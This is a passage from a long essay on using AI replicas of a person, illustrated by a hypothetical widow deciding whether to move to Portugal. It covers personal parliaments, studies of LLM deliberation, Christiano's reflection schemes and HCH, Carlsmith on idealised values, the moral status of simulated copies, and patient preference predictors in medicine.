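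A worse problem arises if most of the paths a person's life could take would drive them insane. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that filling seats at random would then produce "a vote by the mad". Screening the members could prevent this, but whoever screens them decides which changes count as madness. A version of Ruth who gives her house to a religious order after two years abroad may have lost her judgement or found her faith. Keeping the paths short and ordinary makes such cases rare, but it also makes the parliament less useful for the decisions that would change her most, where she most needs advice.

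Bargaining also rewards threats. Suppose the two movers threaten to vote for staying, which they themselves score at 0, unless the two travellers vote for moving. The travellers can expect 4 if nobody makes a threat, 3.7 if they give in to this one, and about 3.1 if they refuse and the movers carry it out. So they should give in if they believe the threat. That raises the movers' own expectation from 3.4 to 5.7, although they have offered the travellers nothing and have only shown themselves willing to damage their own interests.

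The builder can prevent this by fixing in advance what happens if talks fail. Each member's vote would then go to her honest favourite, and the software would accept only deals that leave every member at least as well off as the lottery those votes produce. The movers' demand would fail because it leaves the travellers with 3.7 instead of 4, while the plan to split the year would pass. The drawback is that the outcome now depends heavily on this lottery, which the builder sets by handing out the seats.

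The hardest objection is that the replicas' scores may not be comparable. Economists have long doubted that anyone can compare one person's pleasure with another's, and in a parliament the same doubt seems to apply within a single person. Rosati cites an essay by Allan Gibbard, who defends a view he also finds in Sidgwick, that comparing utility is as much of a problem within one person as between people. If so, nobody can say whether a mover's 10 means more than a stayer's 6, even though both scores are Ruth's.

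Scores from versions of one person are easier to compare than scores from strangers, because the versions share a past. Members whose paths divided last spring all remember the same sixty years, so the builder could ask each of them to place the three options between events from those years, such as the winter the roof leaked and the week her daughter was born. This would give the scores a common reference, though a member's later experience may have changed how she looks back on those events. It also works less well for a member built from the records up to 2016, before she was widowed.

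A parliament can avoid the comparison by counting votes instead of scores, as Newberry and Ord do. But if each replica gets one vote, strong feelings count only through bargaining. Rescaling also affects how much they count, since it gives the stayers' mild preference, with a spread of two points, the same weight as the movers' spread of ten. The builder therefore has to decide how much strong feelings should count, whichever rule they use. The winner is best understood as an example of what Infante and colleagues call regularisation, a ranking that the method has partly made, and Ruth should see how the winner changes from one rule to another.

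### InnerPond

*InnerPond* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system built for real users, though it doesn't take votes. The system gives each of a person's inner voices a separate AI agent, so that the person can arrange them and listen to them talk. It draws on Dialogical Self Theory, from psychology, which describes the self as many positions in conversation, such as "I as dreamer" and "I as fearful". In this theory, a person can also step back and observe these positions from a "meta-position".

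The 17 participants were South Korean students and recent graduates, aged 27 on average, each choosing between two careers. A week before the session, they completed questionnaires about their personality and work values, listed their strengths and weaknesses, and described both careers. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned this information into about ten voices with names such as "Myself, Seeking Stability". The researchers told it to divide the voices evenly between those relevant to both careers and those specific to each one. A parliament needs a rule of this kind for allocating seats.

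Each voice appeared on screen as a lotus leaf on a pond. Participants could edit, add or delete leaves, answer questions to fill out a leaf's story, and talk to a leaf one-on-one. They then changed the leaves' size, colour and position to show how the voices related to one another. Finally, they picked two leaves and a topic for a group conversation, which they could join or watch by pressing "Skip". A controlling prompt managed the turns so that neither voice dominated.

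Jeon and colleagues first planned a group chat in which the voices would compete. They dropped the idea because it implied that one voice must win, and they wanted the voices to coexist. InnerPond therefore avoids picking a winner, the step that causes most of the trouble in a personal parliament, but it also doesn't identify which career the person prefers.

Nine of the 17 participants kept every voice the system gave them, and most of the others removed only one or two. Twelve added voices of their own. One participant doubted a voice called "Drained by Socializing" at first, but kept it because seeing it listed with the others made her consider it. Another complained that a voice called "Longing for the Prestige of Professorship" exaggerated her motives. Park and colleagues measured the same kind of exaggeration in replicas of people's politics. Choice blindness may have led some participants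 to accept voices that were wrong about them.

The conversations helped some participants consider their options more evenly. One said that when he thinks alone, one side tends to dominate. Another reported, "Seeing both answers, I realized which one really appealed to me." The exchange helped her form or uncover a preference, and she made the judgement herself. Others found the conversations tiring. An anxious voice that stayed in character kept returning to the same worries, and a participant who wasn't used to introspection struggled to think of anything to ask.

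When the researchers telephoned two weeks later, 16 of the 17 participants took the call, and many said they were still noticing the voices in daily life. One had realised that she applied for jobs she didn't want because the market made her anxious. These self-reports followed a single two-hour session with two researchers in the room, meditative music and dim lights. Jeon and colleagues were studying how people experience such a system, not whether it works. They did not compare it with a single chatbot, so it is not yet known whether ten voices help more than one.

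### Whether model-played members deliberate

A personal parliament needs members who respond to each other's reasons. If they only repeat their opening positions, the builder could skip the debate and count their initial scores. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) tests whether language models in groups respond to each other's reasons, using questions from citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people meet to discuss public policy.

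The experiment consisted of 1,980 runs with five AI agents each, covering 12 topics and 11 combinations of models from late 2025. In every run, each agent answered a survey twice, rating a list of considerations, such as statements about cost or fairness, and ranking several policies. The agents discussed the topic for two rounds between the surveys in two-thirds of the runs and did not discuss it in the rest.

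Flechtner scored the groups with the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for human assemblies. For each pair of participants, it takes the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and the correlation between their policy rankings. The group's score is

index = 1 − 2 × (average absolute difference between the two correlations).

If two people's ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.6 and their rankings of the policies at 0.5, the difference is 0.1 and the pair scores 0.8. A high score means that people agree about the policies about as much as they agree about the considerations, so a group can score well without reaching agreement.

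The agents' discussions scored 2.94 on an automated 0-to-4 measure of respect, justification and engagement, close to the 2.98 for human speakers in a European deliberative poll. But discussion raised the agents' index by only 0.029 (confidence interval −0.004 to 0.076), even with instructions to engage with each other's arguments, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. They improved most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, and got worse on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala. Ruth's decision involves both a practical question, whether she can let the house, and one that isn't, how much she owes her daughter.

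The agents also started out very similar, with an average distance of about 6.5 between their survey answers, compared with 18.8 among people. Discussion brought people closer together and moved the agents slightly further apart. Flechtner treats this lack of diversity as a failure, which is fair for a citizens' assembly. In a personal parliament, the low figure is not in itself a fault, because versions of Ruth should resemble each other more than random citizens do. But they may resemble each other because one language model wrote all their answers, and the builder could then mistake their agreement for certainty on Ruth's part.

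In a smaller pilot of 60 runs, Flechtner gave the agents distinct personas based on groups of real participants. The agents' starting distance rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the index did not improve. In the human assemblies, discussion brought people's policy rankings closer together and had a somewhat smaller effect on their ratings of the considerations. Among the personas, agreement on the considerations rose by 0.066, while agreement on the policies hardly changed.

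Flechtner infers that the models adjust their considerations to fit their policy preferences. The pilot doesn't establish this, since the considerations could converge for other reasons and the pilot covered only three topics and two models. The instructions may also explain part of the result. Each agent was told to "adopt this viewpoint consistently" in both the discussion and the survey, so an agent that stuck to its preferred policy was following instructions. InnerPond's anxious voices got stuck in a similar way.

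Ruth's builder faces the same difficulty. With weak instructions, the members may agree because they are the same model, and with strong ones they may disagree because the builder told them to. A newer model might manage better, and the builder can test for both problems. The builder can record each member's scores before and after the debate, and run the debate several times, to see whether arguments change votes or the changes are random. The builder can then keep the same seats and paths but replace Ruth's records with those of another widow of her age. If the parliament still recommends six months in Portugal, the recommendation didn't come from Ruth's records.

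## Letting replicas reflect for longer than the person could

A builder can let a replica think for far longer than the person it represents. Ruth might spend an evening on the question of Portugal, while a simulated Ruth could in principle spend ten years on it, reading every relevant book and arguing with several copies of herself. Some writers on AI have proposed that a person's real wishes are the ones they would hold at the end of such a process. Nobody has run such a process, but a builder who has a language model reason for an hour before it answers as Ruth is already doing a small version of it, and has to decide how the replica should think and when it should stop.

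### Defining a person's wishes by a process

Bostrom, who also suggested the moral parliament, uses the term indirect normativity for giving an AI system a way to find out what is valuable, in place of a list of values. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a formula:

*U*(*w*) = how good the person would judge the world *w* to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The system then takes the action with the highest expected *U*. If *w* is a version of the next five years in which Ruth goes to Porto, *U*(*w*) is the score she would give those years once she had reflected properly. Nearly all the difficulty is in defining "idealised".

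In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2012) replaced that word with a procedure exact enough to write as mathematics. He explained parts of it further in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion from the same year.

1. Collect a large amount of data about one person, including brain scans, and define the person as the program that best explains the data. Finding that program would take a brute-force search that no real computer could finish, but the definition only has to pick it out.
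2. Define a simulated environment in which this person has unlimited computing power.
3. Let the person think for as long as they like. Christiano expected them to start by making their surroundings pleasant and creating a community to work with, perhaps from copies of themselves.
4. Take whatever the person finally produces. Christiano thought this would probably be a single number, which the simulated people could define so that it rewarded the behaviour they wanted.
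5. Have the AI system act so as to make that number as large as possible. The system doesn't need to run the simulation if it can work out roughly what the result would be.

Christiano claimed that this was the first precise goal to be "not terrible", meaning a system could pursue it without obviously terrible consequences. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling powerful AI.

The procedure needs a copy so faithful that the simulated Ruth remains Ruth after centuries in surroundings no human has experienced. Data about her ordinary life can't confirm that a copy is that faithful. The search for a copy could also find the wrong program. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already warned against choosing the shortest program that fits the data. If the universe follows simple laws, the shortest program that reproduces Ruth's behaviour may be a description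 of the whole universe, and the builder would have learned nothing about Ruth in particular.

Each simplification of the model is also a decision about values, so simplifying doesn't avoid the problem. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) gives the example of hunger. A builder might leave it out because hungry people reason badly and are less generous, but people care about the hungry partly because they know what hunger is like. In Ruth's case, the builder would have to decide whether to include grief. A Ruth who felt none would think more clearly about the boiler and the rents in Porto, but she might no longer care about the house for the reasons the real Ruth does.

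Relying on one mind for a very long time also raises objections about its surroundings. One critic in the 2012 discussion asked Christiano to imagine that the critic had kidnapped him, shut him in a box for life and told him to answer one moral question. The critic thought Christiano might answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that unlimited computing power would allow a far better life than that, but conceded that the person's values might change in other ways. For example, she would soon realise that she was in a hypothetical situation and might start to care more about hypothetical people. Other critics said that someone who completely controlled their surroundings could put off the question for ever, or that small early choices about those surroundings could determine everything that followed.

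### Copies that think for a day

In 2016 Christiano gave the name HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", to a scheme in which no copy has to last for centuries. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano described HCH as his best way so far of specifying a person's enlightened judgement, though he thought it had plenty of problems.

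Suppose Ruth asks whether she should go to Portugal. The copy who receives the question has one day, and passes three smaller questions to other copies: whether Ruth can afford it, how she would cope with a winter alone, and what she owes her daughter. The copy who gets the question about winter asks three more, including how Ruth managed when her husband was in hospital. If every copy asks three questions and the process stops after four rounds, 121 copies take part (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81). Together they have spent four months on the problem, but none of them has lived more than a day longer than Ruth.

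*Implementing our considered judgment*, also by Christiano, gives the mathematics of the same idea. Let *J* be a machine that answers questions, and let *R*[*J*] be the answers a person would give after a few days with access to *J*. The machine gives the person's considered judgement when

*J* = *R*[*J*],

so that consulting it and thinking further would change nothing. A theorem about fixed points guarantees that at least one such *J* exists, if the machine may answer at random. But there can be more than one. If Ruth passes the whole question to her copy and always accepts the reply, then "go" is a stable answer and so is "stay". She gets a real answer only if the copies break the question into smaller ones that someone can eventually settle directly. This works for chess, where a player can ask about the position after each possible move until the game ends. It is less clear what the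 last step would be for the question of what Ruth owes her daughter.

Christiano also considers an answer so persuasive that every copy that reads it repeats it. He hopes the copies could catch such failures by checking one another in great detail, provided each check removes more errors than it adds. He admits that the scheme wouldn't help a four-year-old, who wouldn't know what to ask, but he thinks an adult with a few days probably would know.

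HCH requires less of each copy than the 2012 procedure does, because a copy only has to behave as Ruth would for a day. But it depends on many copies. If each of the 121 copies is right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the final answer, the final answer is right only about 30% of the time. If each is right 95% of the time, the final answer is right about once in 500 times. Real mistakes are rarely so damaging, and copies can check one another, but they can't catch an error they all share. The most accurate replicas that Park and colleagues tested matched only about three in four survey answers.

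A builder would have to use a program that predicts Ruth, and *Implementing our considered judgment* suggests a useful way to check it. The program passes one question in a hundred to the real person and predicts her answers to the rest. Christiano noticed that these test questions shouldn't be random strings of text. Almost all such strings are gibberish, so a program could predict her reaction to 99.999% of them and still fail on every question that made sense. He therefore has the program learn from questions like those the copies ask. Ruth's builder should do the same, since a replica that passes a test about invitations and car repairs may answer another replica's question about guilt badly. With 121 copies, though, a rate of one in a hundred means that Ruth herself would answer about one question.

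### Choosing how to reflect

Even perfect copies would need instructions about how to reflect. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealised version of them would value it. He was sympathetic to this view and had used something like it.

Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time, watch other people's lives and see how different choices would turn out. He then lets the ghost copy itself, invite other people, use any technology, and have some copies alter their own minds while others watch for trouble. It can found a parliament or a civilisation, and eventually report back on what it values. Carlsmith would trust the early reports a good deal. But as the ghosts become harder to understand, he finds it harder to say whether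 they have discovered something or gone wrong.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself whose brain is the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. It can't explain why, except that the result is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, and it insists that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree with it if he went through the process that produced it, but that doesn't tell him whether to trust the process.

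More facts won't settle what the person authentically prefers, just as perfect information didn't settle whether Infante and colleagues' SuperReasoner should take the cake or the fruit. A builder who has the replica reflect calmly, with great empathy, or with a strong wish for consistency has already decided which of the person's attitudes should take priority.

If the builder asks Ruth how she would like to reflect, she may be as torn about this as she is about Portugal, and her answer might depend on her mood or what she read last. She could also be mistaken. She might choose a method because it seems sensible, then learn that it would lead her to give up seeing her sister. She might reasonably reject the method for that reason, so her first choice of method can't be final.

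Asking which method she would choose *after* reflecting is circular. Carlsmith compares it to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to choose one by voting under the best system. Accepting any method that people would approve of after going through it doesn't help either, because almost any method passes. Someone brainwashed into fanaticism about paperclips would probably believe afterward that the brainwashing had helped them see the truth. And if the builder proposes ten copies thinking for a thousand years, Carlsmith asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another team to check the first. A more thorough process is always possible, and nothing marks the point at which the checking is complete.

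Methods of reflection that all look reasonable may also lead to different conclusions. Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns its readers into egoists without making any false statements or errors of logic. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether reading it belongs in a proper reflection. She regards the novel as a kind of brainwashing, but would regard it as an education after reading it. The order of experiences may matter too. A person who falls in love with someone devoted to the Stoics will read Seneca young, and will respond differently to later books as a result.

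Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self can tell a person what to value unless the person chooses to let it. People discover some of what they value, but they also have to decide who to be, and they do so throughout the process. A friend of his was upset to think that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

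This is close to the existentialist idea of self-creation that Giubilini and colleagues drew on. Carlsmith acknowledges that if a choice creates the standard, it is hard to see how the choice could be wrong, or how it differs from picking at random, and he has no worked-out answer. His argument is strongest against treating the result of a simulation as the truth about someone. Ruth could still use the simulation as an adviser, which is how he mostly uses the ghosts himself.

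### An adviser who has become someone else

Connie Rosati (1995) gives a reason to doubt even the advice. To compare the lives open to Ruth, an adviser has to appreciate what each would be like to live, and the ability to do that depends on temperament and on what one already cares about. A sociable person and a solitary one can spend the same month in the same village and learn different things about it. An adviser who could appreciate every life would therefore need a much more flexible personality than Ruth's. An adviser with Ruth's own personality will fail to appreciate some of the lives, but if the builder changes that personality, Ruth can ask why this other woman's reactions should have any authority over her.

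Railton's version of the ideal adviser, who says what she would want for the actual Ruth, answers only part of this. Her advice suits Ruth's situation, but she still judges what is good for Ruth by the adviser's own concerns. Another reply is that the adviser needn't be the same person as Ruth to have authority, but must have developed from her through a chain of ordinary psychological steps. Carlsmith gives a good example against relying on this too heavily: someone could in principle enlarge a dog's mind step by step until it understood everything, but few owners would think the resulting genius should decide whether to put the original dog to sleep.

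L. A. Paul raises a related problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach a person something they could not have learned in any other way, and some also change what the person cares about most. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it and would never go back, but they now judge by a vampire's values. Having a child is a more ordinary example. People who dread losing their freedom may find a year later that it matters less to them, and the change doesn't show which set of values should decide whether to have the child. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

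Ruth's year abroad could be an experience of this kind, and so could ten years of simulated reflection. A defender can point out that Ruth already knows something about being lonely and can talk to widows who went abroad and widows who stayed. This makes the outcome easier to predict, but it doesn't fully answer Paul, because the widows who went may be pleased with their choice only by the standards they acquired there. Still, most of Ruth's values would probably survive a year in Porto, so she could judge much of what happened there by standards she holds now. She couldn't assume that most of them would survive in a replica that had spent a thousand years among its own copies.

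### Trusting only what the paths share

Defenders of long reflection mostly accept that it may not produce a single answer. Yudkowsky responded to this worry about his own proposal, extrapolated volition, by saying that a system should act where the extrapolations agree and do nothing where they don't. Carlsmith accepts a version of this view, on which only the results that a person's idealised selves converge on are binding. Hardly any of his idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake for him, even if those selves disagree about all the harder questions.

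Critics doubt that reflection would converge on much beyond such easy cases. They may be right about extremely long reflection, but a person's decisions often require less convergence. Nearly every plausible future Ruth would want her to open her letters, keep in touch with her daughter and not sell the house in a week.

Other defenders would tolerate more disagreement. One considered a thousand copies of a sensible person who confer at length before deciding. This defender granted that small differences could lead them to different results, but would still gladly accept one of those results at random. That seems reasonable when every likely result is far better than the alternative. But Ruth's three options are all decent, so she would gain very little by giving up the choice between them.

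Christiano, responding to Carlsmith, suggested moving in small steps, with each version of the person approving the next. He thought the early steps would help by removing the risk of extinction and some kinds of destructive conflict, both of which keep people from working out what is good. But he thought the obvious improvements would run out after a few steps, with the hard questions still unanswered.

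It also matters how settled the person already is. Someone with no firm view about where to live has little to lose by accepting the conclusion that most reflection leads to. But a reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that for a person with strong convictions, the process may take away a commitment they think worth keeping. Ruth is undecided about Portugal, but she may be quite certain that she doesn't want to lose touch with her daughter. Her builder could let the replica reconsider Portugal but forbid it to reconsider staying in touch with her daughter.

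### When Ruth's replica should stop

Suppose the builder starts two runs from the same replica of Ruth. One run begins with her letters and emails about her family, and the other with accounts by people who moved abroad after a bereavement. Each run can later look at everything the other has seen. At intervals, the builder asks each run how likely it is that the real Ruth should spend the coming year in Portugal. The figures are invented.

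| Simulated time | Family records first | Life abroad first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% |
| One week | 60% | 62% |
| Three months | 45% | 70% |
| One year | 30% | 80% |
| Ten years | 10% | 95% |

During the first week of both runs, the replica discovers that Ruth's insurance forbids renting out the house but that a different policy would allow it, so the trip looks slightly easier. After that it reaches different conclusions in the two runs, with no identifiable mistake in either. In the run that began with the family, it comes to think that Ruth was happiest in the years when she saw her daughter every day, and it ends by advising her to move at once. In the other, it comes to think that she gave up travelling to suit her husband and shouldn't do so again to suit her daughter.

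The builder could stop the reflection early. One defender of extrapolation compares the process to descending into a valley that looks like a single bowl from a distance but has many hollows at the bottom. Moderate reflection would then show the general direction, and more would only determine which hollow the person ended up in. In the example, a week is enough to correct the error about insurance. But the builder has to fix the limit before seeing any results, because anyone who can stop the family run at either one week or three months can choose what it recommends. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* criticizes Christiano's procedure for replacing the question of what is right with that of how long to run the simulation, about which nobody has useful intuitions. A one-week limit is at least justifiable if the replica takes that long to stop finding factual mistakes.

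Stopping early also keeps whatever prejudices Ruth started with. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AI systems entrusted with high-stakes decisions should let moral arguments change their priorities, and that this would be much better than locking in present values. The argument is weaker for a replica of a living person. If the replica stops after a week, Ruth can keep thinking, so her values are not locked in. If she were permanently unconscious, her values would be locked in, but nobody could ask her whether the replica still represented her after reflecting for longer.

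A more cautious builder would act only where the runs agree. Both runs recommend changing the insurance, and both may recommend keeping the house for now. But two runs are too few to rely on. If 30% of possible runs would reject a recommendation, two runs chosen at random will still give the same verdict 58% of the time. If thirty runs all agree, the builder can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten possible runs would disagree. Even then, as in a parliament, the runs may agree only because one language model produced them all, so the builder should repeat the check with another widow's records. This rule also gives no answer about Portugal, which is what Ruth asked about. While the replica does nothing, she stays in her house, which is one of the three options.

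Reporting both results to Ruth deals with this better. The most useful part of the report would be the point where the runs diverged. If she learns that one version of her decided she had stopped travelling for her husband's sake, and the other never considered it, she can check that against her own memory. The final percentages are much less informative. She shouldn't have to read ten simulated years of argument, because a long, fluent case for either answer might persuade her by its length and fluency alone.

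Finally, the builder could ask Ruth, before she knows the results, which path she would authorise. Asking the replica at the end of each run wouldn't help, because each will probably approve of the path that produced it. Nor would checking that each path moved in small steps, if every stage in both runs would have seemed sensible to the stage before. Ruth might allow a week's reflection, require the replica to consider her daughter's plans, and forbid it to imagine that she no longer grieves. If she later objects to where her rules led, then on Carlsmith's argument she can change them.

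For a living person, it seems best to agree on the limits with her beforehand, run the reflection many times within them, and show her where the runs diverged. If she can't be asked, the builder has good reason to stop once the factual errors are gone. A replica that continued for ten simulated years would be making choices that Ruth never made, and nobody could tell it that it had gone wrong.

### What would be owed to the copies

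Thirty runs of ten years each would total 300 years of a recently widowed woman's life. If the copies only produce text about those years, this may not matter much. If they are detailed enough to have experiences, the builder has created people who grieve, work on someone else's problem and then stop existing. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say that AI development has to avoid two dangers, creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. Those who think consciousness depends on the right computational structure rather than living tissue generally accept that a sufficiently faithful simulation of a brain would be conscious.

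Ruth's permission wouldn't settle the matter. A copy would remember giving it, but could change her mind an hour later. She would presumably be owed at least what a human volunteer is: a true account of her situation, company, relief from distress and a way to stop. It is harder to say whether the builder may end her existence when the work is done. HCH would raise this question more often, since it would create 121 such women and end each after a day. An unhappy copy is also a poor guide to Ruth's wishes, as the critic who imagined the box pointed out.

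Christiano's procedure seems to avoid this problem, because the AI system only has to reason about what the simulated person would conclude, just as Ruth's daughter can predict that her mother would hate a cruise without simulating one. In the 2012 discussion, however, one participant objected that a system might in practice have to run the simulation to get the answer. The daughter's prediction is easy because it relies on a few stable facts about Ruth. Predicting what Ruth would think after ten years of argument with herself may require following the argument, and a model that followed it closely enough could contain much of what made the copies matter morally.

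An abstract model can avoid this by leaving things out, but it may leave out what the builder wanted. Sobel and Paul both hold that some knowledge comes only from having lived through something. If they are right, a model can supply that knowledge about a year alone in Porto only if it has lived through the year there.

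## Deciding what the replica may decide

A replica that predicted all of Ruth's choices correctly would still have no right to make them for her. For decades, hospitals have dealt with this gap between predicting a choice and having the right to make it, because someone else must choose a treatment when a patient is unconscious.

Suppose Ruth is on a ventilator after a stroke. Her doctors think she has perhaps one chance in five of living at home again, and they ask her daughter whether to continue treatment. Ruth never wrote an advance directive, a document stating which treatments a person would accept if they could no longer say. Most people don't write one, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, and existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises.

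Ruth's daughter is her surrogate, the person who decides for a patient who can't. Under the best interests standard, a surrogate picks whatever does most for the patient's overall well-being. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate makes the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgement into a factual question and a moral claim. A replica can help answer the question of what Ruth would choose in these circumstances if she were able to, but it can't help establish the claim that her daughter ought to follow that choice.

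Some legal systems don't fully accept the claim. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents in care planning, notes that doctors in its authors' country need not follow a patient's care plan or appointed proxy when deciding about resuscitation. They have to consider the patient's best interests, so even a perfect prediction of the patient's wishes would not bind them.

### How well relatives predict

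Relatives predict patients' wishes less well than most people would probably guess. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, surrogates were right 68% of the time. A summary on the palliative-care blog Pallimed, *Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness to limit life-sustaining care* (2006), gives a range of about 58% to 70% for different scenarios. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than the relatives the law would have appointed by default.

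It is unclear how much talking beforehand helps surrogates predict a patient's wishes. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such conversations may only make surrogates less likely to answer "don't know". *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* collects studies of scenarios involving cognitive impairment. The median agreement between patients and surrogates was 71%, and some of the studies found that talking beforehand helped. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher predicted the patient's wishes more accurately than those who hadn't.

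*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are "no more reliable than chance", which is wrong if chance means a coin toss that would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. But someone can do better than a coin toss without knowing the patient. If 68% of people would refuse a ventilator in some condition, a stranger who always answered "refuse" would also be right 68% of the time. Patients also change their minds, and the same article cites a review in which about 30% did so unpredictably.

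### A replica with one job

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that it would use large surveys to learn how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, education and religion, then estimate what an unconscious patient would most likely want. Critics objected that Ruth's treatment shouldn't depend on what other women of her age and religion tend to choose.

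In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues responded by proposing the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. They would further train a language model on the patient's emails, posts, medical records or interviews, then ask it what the patient would want. A P4 is therefore a replica that answers only medical questions. Earp's group had not finished testing one when they replied to critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), but other researchers have tested similar systems.

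Starke and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They trained three models on Swiss survey data from 1,811 participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used facts a hospital would probably have on file, and the third added more about the person's own preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. The result is useful, but it covers one yes-or-no question and is only a small gain over the 68% in the older review.

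Results with language models are mixed. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, predicted 70.5% of choices between treatments from a sample of earlier choices. A similar experiment, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, used 50 synthetic patients generated from real people's choices about cancer care. Synthetic patients may well be more consistent than real ones. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models predicted people's moral decisions hardly any better when given 20 examples from the same person. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples matched 82% of decisions, or 76% when "undecided" was a possible answer, so the examples contained information about the individual that the language models did not use. Anyone building a P4 should compare it with a simple statistical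 model as well as with relatives.

Two higher figures need careful reading. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype at the National University of Singapore. If participants saw the recommendation before they judged it, choice blindness may have raised the figure. Earp and colleagues cite a score of about 85% for Park's interview-based replicas, and say that such accuracy in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But that score is normalised, and the surrogates' 68% should be compared with the raw accuracy of about 69%. Even that comparison doesn't mean much, because the questions were so different.

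### The patient's own reasons

Starke and Jox, two developers of the Swiss predictor, argued before they built it that no such system could respect a patient's autonomy (*Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, 2024). They point out that a prediction can be accurate by pure luck. To respect Ruth's autonomy, they argue, someone has to understand the reasoning behind her preferences and apply it to her case, which takes a shared history with her. They add that only another autonomous agent can fully respect a person's autonomy. Because nobody can check an end-of-life decision afterwards, somebody also has to take responsibility for it and live with it, which software can't do.

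Earp and colleagues reply with the example of a grandfather who doesn't want treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. His family would want to know this even if they didn't know why he felt that way. And if reasons do matter, a P4 could give relatives some to assess. It might cite a 1990 email in which a patient wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive like that.

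The grandfather example is convincing. A daughter who follows her father's known wish respects him, whether or not she can explain it. But the P4 adds little in the email example, because the family could read the email themselves. Marchegiani (2026) turns this objection into a dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the records contain the patient's views on the decision, relatives should see the original words with their date and recipient, since training a model strips those details away. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model falls back on what people in general say and puts it in the patient's style. She proposes software that retrieves verbatim passages for and against a treatment and leaves the family to weigh them.

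Her proposal is a good default, but the dilemma leaves out the many cases where the records suggest an answer without stating it, as Park's interviews often did. Ruth may never have mentioned ventilators, but she may have written letters for years about nursing her own mother and what she came to dread from it. Retrieval can find those letters, but someone still has to infer what they imply about a ventilator. A prediction might help with that, as long as the daughter can see which letters it relies on.

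Starke and Jox also argue that, however the model works, surrogates will lose control even if hospitals keep them in charge and use the P4 only as advice. Once it is known to be more accurate than relatives, few surrogates will feel able to overrule it: "De facto, the P4 will decide, not the surrogate." Earp and colleagues would make the P4 optional, require hospitals to leave responsibility with people, and begin with small trials that measure how much pressure families feel to defer. They also include a reviewer's objection that even an optional P4 would make surrogates feel obliged to use it.

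Surrogates seem less deferential than this fear implies, at least when asked in advance. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made such decisions liked the idea of a predictor. The other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A major theme was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. This is awkward for substituted judgement, since it means some surrogates would knowingly depart from what the patient wanted.

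Some patients would be content with that. In 1992, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how strictly doctors and relatives should follow their advance directives if they developed dementia. About 39% would allow no leeway, but 31% would allow complete leeway. People have preferences about who decides as well as what to do. A P4 that reports only "she would refuse the ventilator" leaves out whether Ruth would want her daughter to be free to decide otherwise.

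Developers must also decide what a P4 should predict. Researchers who set out to build a resuscitation predictor, described on BMJ Blogs, had to ask whether to train it on the instructions patients had on file or on those they would have wanted. Earp and colleagues put the patient's deeper values ahead of the choice she would actually have made. If fear of needles would have led her to refuse a drip, they would not count this as a reason to withhold one. This is sensible, but it changes the target from a stated preference to an endorsed or idealised one, which the tests so far don't measure.

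### Earlier and later selves

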